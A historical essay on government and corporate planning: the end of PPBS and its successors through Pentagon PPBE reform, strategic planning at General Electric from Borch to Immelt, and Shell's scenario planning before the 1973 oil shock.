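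### Why it ended

On 21 June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had replaced the Budget Bureau, told agencies in a memorandum that they no longer needed to submit five-year plans, programme memoranda and special studies with their budgets. In the best-known post-mortem, *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the political scientist Allen Schick points out that the memorandum didn't mention PPBS by name. GAO found that the end of PPBS drew "remarkably little comment".

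Schick listed several causes of PPBS's failure. The government introduced the system everywhere at once with little preparation, too few resources and too little support from the top. Good analysts and data were scarce, and the new analysts were tactless towards the people who had been making budgets for years. But he thought the most important cause was that PPBS never became part of routine budgeting. The analysts worked alongside the budget staff and had little influence on the budget's contents.

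Aaron Wildavsky, the leading scholar of how Congress and the agencies bargain over budgets, thought that better preparation would not have helped. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), he argued that nobody had the knowledge or the theory to do programme budgeting. It required officials to define the purpose of everything the government did, predict each programme's results at different levels of spending, and compare results as different as health and education. He wanted the government to keep policy analysis but drop the system, because filling in its forms used up the time of the few people who could do good analysis. He also noted that the Pentagon's good studies had come from a small group of talented people who had spent years at RAND.

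Schick and Wildavsky disagree mainly about whether a slower, better-connected PPBS could have worked. The Pentagon's longer preparation seems to support Schick, but the Pentagon also had an easier job. An analyst can compare the costs of several kinds of missile that do the same thing, while there is no common unit for comparing a hospital with a school. Wildavsky is surely right about using analysis to divide money between whole departments. Schick's explanation fits better when a department compares two ways of training workers. Such comparisons were possible in 1965, but agencies that tried them still found that their budgets were prepared separately from the analysis.

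Congress was also outside the process. Members complained that they had no access to the PPBS documents, and GAO concluded that the system faltered largely because its designers had deliberately developed plans and measures in isolation from Congress. The President had reason not to share the documents, because a paper showing that a programme was not the best use of the money would help a committee that wanted to cut it.

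### Havens's reply

In a 1976 speech to Canadian accountants, Havens, who by then ran GAO's Program Analysis Division, argued that reports of the system's death were exaggerated. He separated the administrative process of plans, memoranda and deadlines from the idea behind it, that officials should know the costs, benefits and alternatives before they decide. He thought the process deserved to die. The people running it had shut out the budget staff, hinting that they should stick to counting beans, and so lost the people who knew how money was allocated.

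According to Havens, after 1971 those same budget staff began asking for explicit costs, benefits, trade-offs and later-year effects as part of the ordinary budget. He thought PPBS became effective "just when (and partly because) people stopped talking" about it as something special. He saw the same ideas in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which required five-year projections of a decision's cost.

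Havens is a valuable witness because he was there, but he also had an interest in praising the office where he had spent those years. He names no budget decision that came out differently. Other evidence supports some of his claim. The five-year projections are in the law, and twenty years later GAO still credited PPBS with a lasting increase in the amount and quality of programme evaluation. It is harder to say whether the analysis would have spread anyway, since universities were training many more economists in those years and government was hiring them.

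If his account is right, the 1971 closure ended the procedure, but the agencies kept some of its habits, and these had more influence once the people who wrote the budget had adopted them.

### Management by objectives and zero-base budgeting

In 1973 President Nixon tried a simpler technique already used in business, management by objectives. His administration asked 21 agencies to name the 10 or 15 most important things they would achieve in the next year, so that the White House would have about 100 objectives to follow. OMB hired 30 "management associates" to track them, and agency heads were supposed to meet OMB's leaders about every two months.

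Some of the first objectives were "the abolition of crime in society" and a cure for cancer. Agency heads cancelled meetings, staff took over the reviews, and the paperwork grew. In the first year, the objectives had no explicit link to the budget. OMB tried to add one in 1974, but Nixon resigned that August, and the objectives President Ford endorsed soon afterwards were the last that agencies had to submit.

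In February 1977, President Carter ordered federal agencies to use zero-base budgeting, which he had used as governor of Georgia, for the budgets they had to submit that autumn. Managers had to justify all their spending, not just the increase over the previous year. Each manager described what the unit could do at several levels of funding, one of them normally below the current level, and officials then ranked these packages against one another.

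Agencies followed the instructions, writing about 25,000 packages and sending some 10,000 to OMB, and one study put the increase in paperwork at 229%. But many managers set their "minimum" at 75% to 90% of current spending without working out what they could do for that money. The Treasury saw little use in ranking the interest on the national debt, which it had to pay anyway. GAO reports that observers could identify few significant budget decisions that came from the exercise, and agencies believed OMB had ignored their rankings. The Reagan administration rescinded the main requirement in August 1981.

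Zero-base budgeting suggests that PPBS did not fail only because it ran in parallel with the budget process. Carter's system replaced the executive branch's budget procedure on schedule and still changed little. Even a plan that is part of the budget process can have no effect if the people making the decisions don't believe its numbers. Congress also continued to receive its budget papers in the old form.

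### The Results Act and its successors

Congress itself wrote the next version, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires agencies to consult Congress on a multi-year strategic plan, set annual performance goals, and report each year on whether they met them. Having learned from the earlier attempts, Congress gave agencies seven years to phase in these requirements, starting with pilot projects, and made the documents public. It also required agencies to measure performance by the "program activities" already in the budget, which reduced the need for crosswalks between plans and budgets.

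The Act did not make funding depend on results. It provided for pilot budgets showing what different amounts of money would achieve, but by 1997 OMB was delaying them by at least a year because very few agencies could do the calculation. Congressional staff told GAO that they didn't want information about results to replace the detailed figures they were used to. They also suspected that agencies would repackage the information to hide poor performance.

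GAO has since repeatedly surveyed federal managers on whether they use the information. The share who said they had performance measures for their programmes rose from 76% in 1997 to 89% in 2007, but the share who said they used such information to set priorities or allocate resources did not clearly rise. Over those ten years, the law led agencies to produce more measures but did little to change how managers said they made decisions.

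Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu analysed these surveys in more detail in a 2012 article in *Public Administration Review*. They asked whether managers who were more involved in the Act's procedures, or in the Bush administration's rating system for individual programmes, used performance information more. Those managers did more of what the procedures required, such as refining goals and measures, but were not much more likely to use the information to solve problems or allocate money. Managers used the information more where they thought their leaders were committed to results, which is close to what Marvin and Rouse had found in 1969. These findings rest on managers' own reports, which probably overstate use.

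Amendments to the Act that President Obama signed in January 2011 require large agencies to choose a few priority goals and review progress on each of them every quarter. These reviews resemble Nixon's meetings, but the law now requires them. GAO's 2020 survey of managers found a clear increase in the use of performance information across government, the first since it began calculating a comparable score in 2007. The reviews may have helped, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of other changes. A 2018 law on evidence in policymaking required large agencies to appoint evaluation officers and plan their research, and agencies had much better data by 2020.

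### The Pentagon's version, sixty-five years on

The Pentagon kept its system, though McNamara's analysts lost much of their influence. In 1969 the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had the armed services propose their own programmes within spending limits, and the systems analysis office mostly reviewed their proposals. The five-year plan survived after the office lost the power to write it, partly because the services had learned to use it themselves. A weapon that gets into the later years of the plan has a good claim on next year's budget.

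In 2003 the department added "execution" to the name, which became Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, or PPBE. The steps still resemble the original ones. Officials issue planning guidance, each service proposes a five-year programme, the department reviews it, and the first year becomes the budget request. Congress receives the request along with the five-year figures. The process takes so long that work on a budget starts about two years before the money is available.

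That delay is the main modern complaint. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), which Congress set up in the defence law for 2022, concluded in its final report that the process had served the country ably for many years but could no longer respond quickly enough. Its chair and vice chair, Hale and Lord (2024), made the case to the Senate Armed Services Committee that March, pointing to strategic rivals and fast-changing technology. Defense Daily's *Commission Reviewing DoD Budget Planning Releases Final Report* describes the main proposal as replacing the process entirely with a new "Defense Resourcing System", with 28 recommendations that would take several years to carry out. Cooper's (2024) *Commission on PPBE Reform Outlines Recommendations to Strengthen Defense Resource Planning* also reports the five areas they cover: tying budgets to strategy, innovation, relations with Congress, data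 systems, and the skills of the budget workforce.

One of the recommendations would reorganise the defence budget around major capabilities, so that Congress would see the money for a mission in one place. Hitch had the same aim with his program packages in 1961. The department has had a programme structure ever since, but Congress still votes funds by account, and a crosswalk translates between the two.

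The Department of Defense has taken up the smaller proposals first. Its *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* (January 2025) covers 26 initiatives with goals to meet by 2028. The objectives listed in Executive Gov's *DOD Issues PPBE Reform Implementation Report* include simplifying the path from strategy to budget and modernising the financial systems. Congress also ordered a team from across the department to oversee the work.

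In *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025), the Department of Defense then asked Congress for more freedom to spend and move money after it was appropriated. The department wanted two years instead of one to spend 5% of its operating funds. It also wanted to move up to $40 million between procurement lines, and up to $100 million within science and technology, without the usual approval, where the limit had been $15 million. These changes would make it easier to depart from the plan during the year, which is sensible if the plan is two years old when it takes effect. They would do little to address the commission's larger complaint that strategy did not determine the budget.

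In November 2025 the department, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, announced a large reform of how it buys weapons. As *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* explains, the three memoranda behind the announcement dealt with acquisition, requirements (how the department decides what it needs) and foreign military sales. They left the budgeting process in place, so Stanford Gordian Knot Center's *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* overstates the change when it claims that the reform "finally killed the last vestiges" of McNamara's system. The comptroller's page, Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, treats PPBE as a working process that the department wants to modernise.

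Reform efforts in 2026 resembled those of Johnson's budget officials. In September the Pentagon set up a team to find waste and shift spending. According to Federal News Network's *Pentagon launches team to find waste, shift spending* (2026), officials hope the team will last because it sits inside the bureaucracy it is meant to reform. In AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026), the defence analyst Mackenzie Eaglen warns that the current reforms will not produce lasting results without sustained support and structural change. The record since 1961 supports her, with the exception of the five-year plan. Because the services need that plan to get their money, it has outlasted every attempt to replace it.

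## Strategic planning at General Electric

At General Electric (GE), the American maker of turbines, jet engines, light bulbs and refrigerators, the executives who heard each unit's plan also approved its budget for the following year. The civilian agencies under programme budgeting lacked this arrangement. *GE's Two-Decade Transformation* (Bartlett and Wozny, 1999) reports that hundreds of other companies imitated GE's system in the 1970s. Jack Welch, who became chief executive in 1981, dismantled much of it within a few years, and both supporters and critics of formal planning have used the company as an example ever since.

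### Planning before 1970

GE started planning several years ahead in the 1940s, when a planning committee and an engineering council drew up proposals for expanding into chemicals and other new markets. Ralph Cordiner, who ran the company from 1950 to 1963, split it into dozens of departments but did not create one for planning. According to Magdanov's Russian article *Взлет и падение стратегического планирования* ("The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning," 2013), executives shared responsibility for planning, with the vice-presidents for marketing research and management consulting taking the lead.

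Cordiner's successor, Fred Borch, thought decentralisation had gone too far. He enlarged the corporate strategy staff under John McKitterick, a former subordinate from marketing, and in 1965 the staff assembled a Growth Council of insiders and outside experts to recommend where GE should expand. *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024), a history by a former employee, reports that the council endorsed GE's three existing gambles, on commercial jet engines, computers and nuclear power. It also recommended expanding into home entertainment, planned communities and education.

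GE followed much of this advice, with poor results. An education venture with *Time* magazine soon collapsed. The department that made nose cones for missiles tried cleaning up cattle feedlots and building prefabricated houses. In 1970 GE sold its computer business to Honeywell on the recommendation of three executives who were not computer experts: McKitterick, finance vice-president Reginald Jones and the company's chief lawyer. The council's advice on jet engines looks better. Anyone reviewing it after five years would have misjudged it, because the engines were still losing money in 1970, but by the end of the decade they powered nearly 400 airliners.

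GE's sales doubled during the 1960s, from $4.2 billion to $8.7 billion, but earnings rose only from $200 million to $329 million, so its profit margin fell from 4.8% to 3.8%. Managers had little reason to think far ahead. Their bonuses depended on the previous year's results, and few stayed in one job for more than three years, so a manager who signed a five-year plan would normally have moved on before it ended.

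### How GE graded a business

Borch hired the consulting firm McKinsey, and around 1970 GE added 43 strategic business units on top of its existing 10 groups, 46 divisions and 190 departments. Each unit was a part of the company with its own customers and competitors, so one manager could plan for it as if it were a separate firm. Some units were whole groups and others were single departments. Headquarters had 43 plans to read, whereas planning by department would have produced 190.

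Each unit wrote its own plan, supervised by corporate planners. The planners then placed the unit on a nine-box grid that GE and McKinsey had developed. One side of the grid measured how attractive the industry was, using factors such as size, growth and profitability. The other measured GE's strength in that industry, using factors such as market share, technology and costs. Units in the three best boxes were green, and GE would invest to make them grow. Units on the diagonal were yellow, and GE would invest in them selectively and aim for steady earnings. GE expected red units to produce cash until it closed or sold them.

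GE meant the colours to change managers' behaviour as well as their budgets, so it weighted bonuses by colour. Heads of green units were rewarded more for preparing for the future, and heads of red units more for the current year's profit.

GE's managers used judgement as well as arithmetic, but a simplified numerical example shows how they arrived at a grade. Suppose planners score an industry from 1 to 5 on three factors, and call anything below 2.33 low and anything above 3.67 high. The unit makes electrical generators, and GE has a strong position in that business. The market growth score depends on a forecast of electricity use.

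| Factor | Weight | Score if electricity use doubles in 10 years | Score if it doubles in 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market growth | 40% | 4 | 1 |
| Industry profitability | 40% | 3 | 3 |
| Steadiness of demand | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 3.2 | 2.0 |

A change in the forecast alone can change a unit's rating. With the faster growth, the industry is of medium attractiveness and a strong unit in it is green, but with the slower growth, the industry is unattractive and the same unit is yellow. This mattered at GE because its planners expected electricity use to keep doubling every ten years, and that pace was about to end.

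### The reviews under Jones

Jones became chief executive at the end of 1972. *Business Week* reported at the time that his knowledge of strategic planning had won him the job. Every year, each business filled several thick ring binders with its plan, which then went through a series of corporate reviews. Later in the decade, Jones split the yearly cycle into two rounds. Session 1 integrated these plans with the company's investment planning, and Session 2 tied them to financial forecasts and budgets.

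The process culminated in an hour-long presentation to Jones and his senior executives, at which the manager asked for next year's money. Wise, who ran the slide projectors at some of these presentations, saw managers read from typed scripts, illustrated by hundreds of slides, while the executives listened in silence and occasionally dozed. Jones asked a technical question, possibly one that someone had given him, and then promised to consider the request seriously.

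The review meeting sounds like theatre, and Wise certainly thinks it was, but he saw only the meeting. Large budget decisions may well be settled in the weeks before the presentation, when planners send back drafts and tell managers what won't pass. Even if the meeting was theatre, the review was a real decision point, because every business had to put its claims in writing before it got its money.

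The system's size was also a problem. Jones could not keep up with 43 plans, and in 1977 he added a layer of "sectors" above the units because, he said, "the review burden had to be carried on more shoulders". The new layer added more reviews and paperwork. Businesses hired their own planners to prepare the binders, along with speechwriters and photographers for the presentations.

The number of people involved is harder to pin down than it should be, because the counts mix planners with other headquarters staff.

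| Period | Who ran the planning | Planners at headquarters | All headquarters staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | Vice-presidents, as part of wider jobs | No separate unit | A few hundred |
| Late 1970s | Corporate planners, with more in each business | About 200 | About 2,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Heads of the businesses | 100 after the first cut, then fewer | Under 500 |

The figure of 200 comes from Bartlett and Wozny. *Business Week* reported in 1984 that Welch had cut the corporate planning group from 58 people to 33. The two counts must use different definitions of a planner, but by either count he removed about half.

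### What Welch cut, and why

Welch had built GE's plastics business and had little patience with headquarters. Managers who arrived with the usual scripts and slides had to answer unrehearsed and often brutal questions. According to Bartlett and Wozny, he halved the planning staff, then scrapped the planning system and the remaining corporate planners. In 1985 he removed the sectors, so the businesses reported directly to him.

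A five-page playbook for each business replaced the binders. It gave one page each to the state of the market, competitors' recent moves, GE's response, the greatest threat over the next three years, and GE's plan for dealing with that threat. The 14 playbooks came to 70 pages, which one person could read in an evening. Welch discussed them with his 14 business heads, with no staff in the room.

Welch gave several reasons. One was that staff got in the way. He said GE did not need "the questioners and checkers, the nitpickers who bog down the process", and that every staff member should ask how to make the people running the businesses more competitive. Another was that strategy belonged to the people who knew the market. GE's company magazine, Monogram (1982), reported that he told a management conference that headquarters would no longer develop strategy. The managers would do the planning,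 and he would go over it with them every time.

He also doubted that anyone could plan a company of that size in detail. In a talk to stock analysts in December 1981, he read out a letter to *Fortune* that drew on the Prussian general Clausewitz to argue that detailed plans fail because of chance, poor execution and an opponent with a will of his own. In the same talk he set GE's one general rule, which was to fix, sell or close any business that was not first or second in its market.

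Yet Welch did not think the planning had always been bad. *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (Mintzberg, 1994) quotes him recalling that the system was "dynamite" when GE first put it in, because the thinking was fresh. Then, he said, GE hired a head of planning, who hired others, and the books got thicker and the covers harder. His complaint about the growth in staff fits the chronology, since the worst of the paperwork came after 1977, and it suggests that GE might have kept a smaller system.

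### Decisions that can be traced to the plans

A chief executive's dislike of a planning system is weak evidence that the system had no effect, so it helps to examine the large decisions of the 1970s one at a time.

In 1972 GE's strategic planners studied whether gas turbines could challenge the steam turbines that GE sold to electricity companies. They concluded that a serious attempt would cost too much and that the money might be better spent on nuclear reactors. GE took the advice. Thomas Lee, a GE power engineer and manager, wrote in 1990 that this was a mistake because it delayed the combined-cycle plant, which also uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. According to *Corporate Transformation, Diversification, and Managerial Perception* (Miyata, 2017), a thesis comparing GE with its rival Westinghouse, such plants made up 35% of the generating capacity installed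 each year by 1993.

Lee probably overstates the damage. From 1978 to 1987, American law sharply restricted burning natural gas in new power stations, so GE could not have sold many of the plants at home anyway, and it was among the leaders when the market developed. Still, the planners' 1972 study survives, and GE followed its recommendation.

In another case GE avoided a loss by ignoring its planners. The power business had relied on their estimate that electricity use would keep doubling every decade, or growing 7.2% a year, and planned a $300 million expansion of its generator factories. John Fisher, a physicist at GE's think tank in California whom Wise calls a corporate gadfly, argued that the next doubling would take 25 years, or 2.8% a year. Lee recalled that GE dropped the expansion because of Fisher's analysis, and that a wave of cancelled orders in late 1974 proved him right. The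 lesson did not spread within GE, where as late as 1979 the vice-president over the nuclear business expected the United States to have more than 200 reactors by 2000, though the number peaked at 108.

GE's largest investment of the 1970s seems to have bypassed its planners. In 1976 Jones bought Utah International, a mining company whose main business was selling coking coal to steelmakers, in what was then the biggest merger in American history. He wanted steady cash and a hedge against inflation. William Rothschild, a senior executive in corporate planning, later said the purchase had shocked him. He thought the cash forecasts were too optimistic and the two companies too different. Miyata shows that by 1980 Utah supplied 5% of GE's revenue and 14% of its operating profit. For a few years Jones looked right, but Utah's profits then fell, and Welch sold it. Eliasson had found that major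 ventures at other large firms also bypassed the planners.

Two of GE's best businesses grew without much help from the plans either. Jones thought GE Credit, the lending arm, was taking too many risks and told a subordinate to replace its manager with someone more conservative. The subordinate refused, and GE Credit's earnings then grew 18% a year from 1976 to 1981. GE's medical scanners came from a crash programme that Walt Robb, the manager of the medical business, ran with the company's research laboratory.

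The grid should have mattered most for ordinary investments. Between 1977 and 1980, GE's technical and materials businesses rose from 22% to 27% of revenue, and power systems fell from 17% to 15%. A grid would have pushed money in that direction, but power would have shrunk anyway because utilities were cancelling orders. Allen (1977), in *Diagramming GE's planning for What's Watt*, reviewed the results of planning and resource allocation from 1971 to 1976, but he ran corporate strategy at GE at the time, so he was not a neutral judge. A better test would compare each unit's colour with its capital spending in the following years.

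The grid had a colour for businesses that GE should run down or sell, but Wise finds that the company sold only a few minor ones in the 1970s. In 1980 Daniel Fink, GE's head of planning, complained that the company's picture of 1984 had the same products and strategy as 1979, even though the world was changing rapidly. Between 1981 and 1990, Welch sold more than 200 businesses, which had brought in a quarter of GE's 1980 sales. The difference was probably one of willingness to sell, since each unit's manager wrote its plan and few managers recommend closing their own unit. Welch may have learned from ten years of plans which businesses were weak, which would be a real benefit of the planning, though it is hard to prove.

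### Did GE stop planning?

In a 2008 study in *Long Range Planning* covering 1940 to 2006, the management scholars William Ocasio and John Joseph concluded that GE transformed its strategic planning rather than abandoning it. The usual story, told by Mintzberg and in many accounts of Welch, is that GE was among the first companies to adopt strategic planning and among the first to abandon it.

Ocasio and Joseph, as Magdanov summarises them, conclude that Jones's system survived in heavily reworked form as the "GE Operating System". They base their case on the yearly calendar. Welch threw out the binders and the old name but kept the Session 1 and Session 2 reviews and added a third. The businesses still wrote plans, and headquarters still questioned the plans and tied them to budgets. Over time the reviews shifted from each unit's position to company-wide initiatives. In 1991 GE gave some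 corporate planning duties to a new vice-president for financial planning. Welch also set up a group of more than 20 business-school graduates with consulting experience, led by a recruit from the Boston Consulting Group, to promote good ideas across the businesses.

Bartlett and Wozny's statement that Welch removed all the remaining corporate planners is too strong, or at least GE soon hired new ones. In September 1982, when Welch was already cutting, the trade journal *Planning Review* published an article called "For G.E., Planning Crowned by Success". *G.E. = Giant Entrepreneur?*, in a later issue, is Allio's interview with Michael Carpenter, GE's vice-president for corporate business development and planning. The planning department had been through a "trial by fire", but it still had a head, and its planners had a new role in analysing strategy. A second study by Joseph and Ocasio,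 *Architecture, attention, and adaptation in the multibusiness firm* (2012), stresses the channels through which headquarters and the units dealt with problems together.

How much of this counts as planning depends on the definition. If planning requires designated staff, Welch ended most of it, because the businesses' own managers took it over. But GE never stopped planning if the essential part is that each business must defend its plans on a fixed date every year to the people who control the money. Magdanov, who is arguing against Mintzberg, leans on the second definition, but they disagree less about the facts than it seems. Welch abolished the planning unit and kept the annual decision point. Havens described a similar outcome in Washington after 1971.

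### Why the later results do not settle it

GE's profits rose soon after Welch cut the planning staff, but nobody can separate the effect of having fewer planners from the effects of other changes. Operating profit went from $1.6 billion in 1981 to $2.4 billion in 1985, while revenue grew only from $27.2 billion to $29.2 billion. In the same years Welch cut tens of thousands of jobs, sold weak businesses and bought new ones. The economy came out of recession, and a 1981 tax law relieved GE of federal income tax for three years. Welch also inherited sound finances from Jones, which helped pay for his changes.

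Westinghouse made many of the same products as GE and also used strategic planning tools, but GE's earnings rose from 2.7 times Westinghouse's in 1971 to 3.8 times in 1980. Miyata traces much of the gap to uranium. Both companies had promised to supply their reactor customers with fuel at fixed prices, but only GE had also fixed the price it would pay. When uranium went from under $10 a pound to about $40, Westinghouse refused to deliver and 27 utilities sued. The affair had cost Westinghouse $435 million by the end of 1980. GE's careful purchasing contract mattered more to the gap than any difference in how the two companies planned.

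GE's later decline has produced the opposite argument. In Chicago Booth's *Three Strategy Lessons from GE’s Decline*, James Schrager, who teaches strategy there, writes that Welch left before his lack of long-term planning was exposed. Welch bought leading companies at fair prices and had no plan for when that stopped working. Private-equity firms copied the method and bid up prices, and GE's finance arm crashed in 2008 and 2009. GE lost its place in the Dow Jones Industrial Average in June 2018.

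Schrager is right that GE was slow to see the end of cheap acquisitions. But most of the long decline took place under Jeffrey Immelt, who succeeded Welch in 2001 and brought back long-range planning. He set up a Commercial Council that looked at technology and other conditions 10 to 15 years ahead, and strategy+business reported two years into his tenure that executives at GE's training centre were studying long-range planning again. He also spent about $175 billion on more than 300 companies. Schrager could reply that the damage predated Immelt, which is at least partly true of the finance arm. But a planning staff like Jones's seems unlikely to have prevented it, since the roughly 200 planners at GE's headquarters in the 1970s also assumed that the trend behind the company's growth would continue.

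## Scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell

General Electric's planners relied on a growth trend until it failed. Some planners at Royal Dutch/Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil group, began to doubt their own trend in 1967, and from 1971 a small team at the London head office wrote scenarios instead of a single forecast. Scenarios are different, internally consistent accounts of the future that managers use to test decisions. After the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's scenarios became widely admired in business. People who worked on the scenarios disagree about how much they changed what Shell built and bought.

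### The Unified Planning Machinery

For ten years after the Second World War, Shell planned mainly in physical terms, scheduling tankers, pipelines and refineries to keep up with demand. In 1965 it introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a worldwide system for the whole chain from the oilfield to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the other five in outline. Pierre Wack, the French economist who led the scenario team, wrote in *Scenarios* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1985) that managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same".

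*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history drawn from Wack's papers at Oxford, describes the Machinery as a computerised linear programme, which finds the cheapest way to meet given demands within given limits. Such a programme can work out which refinery should supply Hamburg, for example, but it needs a forecast of Hamburg's oil demand in six years as an input. Shell based that forecast on past growth.

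Six years soon seemed too short, since an oil project takes years to build and many more to pay for itself. In 1967 Ted Newland, who had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria, wrote a study of the company's prospects to the year 2000. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that Newland estimated the world would need another 110 million barrels a day by then, about three times what it was using. He doubted that the industry could supply this without provoking a political conflict. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead, and they too concluded that sellers would soon control the market. If they were right, better calculation would not help, because the figures going into the Machinery were wrong.

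Shell gradually replaced the Machinery with scenarios. It tried them in 1971 while still running the old system, extended them to head offices and some large national companies in 1972, and recommended them to the whole group in 1973.

### The first scenarios

The idea came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold studies of the future to large companies. Wack tried it at Shell's French company. He took two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market, and combined them into four futures. Planning for each one in the detail the Machinery required would have almost quadrupled the work. The four futures also led to obvious and conflicting advice.

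The London team repeated the mistake on a larger scale in 1971, with four scenarios. In the first, existing trends continued. In the second, the producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel. In the third, economic growth was half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Top managers could not use the scenarios because they had no basis for judging between them. They routinely decided whether to risk $50 million on exploration, but for those decisions they had geological theory and the record of similar fields.

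### What was already bound to happen

Wack's answer was to separate what was predetermined from what was uncertain. He gave the example of a flood on the Ganges, which is predetermined once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river. The flood will reach the foot of the Himalayas within two days and Benares several days later.

The team looked for similar causes in the oil market, starting with the producers. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years, as companies found more oil than they pumped, and then to shrink. A government in that position would do better to pump less and charge more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but the oil companies' plans called for it to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn far more than it could usefully spend. Oil left in the ground might well keep its value better than money in the bank. No large exporter had both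 ample reserves and a need for all the revenue those reserves could bring.

On the buyers' side, American oil and gas production had stopped growing or soon would, and nuclear plants were behind schedule, so imports had to cover nearly all of the growth in energy use. If a country uses 100 units of energy, 10 of them imported oil, and its own production is flat, a 4% rise in energy demand increases its oil imports by 40%. In Japan, oil demand was already growing by about 20% a year.

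The team concluded that supplies would tighten and prices would rise whatever else happened. They did not know when, how far, or how the governments of importing countries would respond. Their best guess for the date was 1975, when the companies' Tehran price agreement with Gulf producers was due for renegotiation.

### Six futures for refineries and tankers

In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. The three A scenarios began with the disruption, and the three B scenarios showed what would have to be true for the managers to avoid it. The middle column of the table follows Wack's article, and the right-hand column spells out the consequences for refineries and tankers, which the article describes only in general terms.

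| Scenario | What happens | Refineries and tankers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Supply disruption; private companies deal with it | Slower growth; build little, country by country |
| A2 | Supply disruption; governments take control | Officials influence who gets oil and what companies may build |
| A3 | Supply disruption; nobody deals with it | Energy crisis; existing plants and ships stand idle |
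| B1 | Ten years of low growth keep demand within supply | Little need for new capacity |
| B2 | Everyone compromises and the world muddles through | Moderate expansion |
| B3 | Enough oil for everyone | Keep building at the old pace |

Only one of the six futures, B3, supported building at the old pace, so a manager didn't have to know which future would come. Most of Shell was planning for B3, which Wack called the "three miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that every oil province would yield what was needed. Shell's explorers gave each province about a 30% chance, so with five provinces and independent chances, the odds of all succeeding would be about 1 in 400. The second was that countries with more money than they could spend would keep emptying their fields to please their customers. The third was that no war, accident or sudden rise in demand would occur while there was no spare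 capacity.

Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. This was close to a decision point, though Wack does not say that strategies lost funding if they failed the test.

By 1973 the team had dropped the B scenarios and treated the disruption as certain. They drew the future as a river running into rapids. For managers who still hoped for a delay, they added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Five years was the typical time to bring a new plant into service, and fifteen the time to pay it off.

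Suppose a refinery would earn Shell $15 million a year until the disruption came, but lose $100 million if the disruption came at once. If the disruption came after five years, Shell would miss out on $75 million in profit by not building. Ignoring interest, building is worthwhile only if the chance of that five-year delay, rather than an immediate disruption, is above 57%. With a fifteen-year delay, the missed profit rises to $225 million and the threshold falls to 31%.

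The team told the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told the refiners and shippers that their businesses were about to become low-growth. Shell had never worried much about building too soon, because growth in demand used up the surplus. If demand grows 7% a year, a 10% surplus of refining capacity lasts about 17 months. At 2% a year, it lasts nearly five years.

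### What Shell did before October 1973

Wack reported that some months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. His count is the best evidence for this period because it goes against his interest. He names no refinery or tanker that Shell cancelled before the embargo. In 1971, Shell's French company, where he had tried his first scenarios, had ordered two of the largest tankers ever built. It took delivery in 1976, during a worldwide surplus of tankers, and sold them for scrap about ten years later. Managers weren't ignoring the 1972 scenarios, since the order came before them, but it shows how long the effects of such decisions last.

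The investment that most clearly followed from the planners' work, a nuclear reactor venture, was a bad one. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist and a member of the scenario team in January 1974, recounts in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that in 1971 the planners expected higher oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomic, which was developing a gas-cooled reactor. Shell concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit, and Gulf bought it out in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, the head of Group Planning, later recalled that Newland's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments. Turnbull also lists South African coal mines, uranium enrichment and the Billiton mining group among Shell's diversifications after 1967. The planners were right that oil would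 become expensive, but they underestimated how long a nuclear industry would take to build.

Shell also warned governments, and British state archives confirm this independently of Shell. In October 1971 its chairman, Sir David Barran, told Edward Heath, the Prime Minister, to expect a major energy crisis, though not for at least ten years. Victor Rothschild, who had left Shell to run Heath's Think Tank, sent a briefing with the same message. Heath feared it would confuse ministers and shelved it. The Department of Trade and Industry still expected oil prices to fall. In May 1973 the Think Tank finished its own energy study, which included a "CRISIS" case with oil at $9 a barrel, so Shell's way of thinking had entered the government. But Britain had hardly changed its policy when the embargo began.

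The planners' own price figures were well below the prices that followed, as the table shows. The two Shell figures come from Jefferson and the Think Tank's from Turnbull.

| Date | Source | Highest price per barrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1971 | Shell study | $2.75 by 1975 |
| January 1973 | Shell, "Energy Crisis" scenario | $6.15 |
| May 1973 | Think Tank, "CRISIS" case | $9 |
| January 1974 | Official price of Gulf crude | $11.65 |

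Jefferson says he had privately given Barran a figure of $10 to $12. He is recalling his own good guess fifty years later, but Turnbull finds that Barran's 1971 warning to Heath contained prices similar to the Think Tank's later ones, which gives the claim some support. The scenarios predicted the direction of prices and the reason for the change much better than the size of the rise. The war that set off the embargo began in October 1973, about two years before the date Wack had picked.

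### Were the scenarios for Shell's managers at all?

Andersson instead reads the scenarios as mainly a way to influence people outside the company. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, argued that oil was a limited resource and should cost more, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, made a similar case about resources in general. Shell feared that governments would respond by controlling or nationalising the industry. In one set of scenarios after another, she finds the same contrast between a prosperous world led by markets and multinationals and a declining one run by the state.

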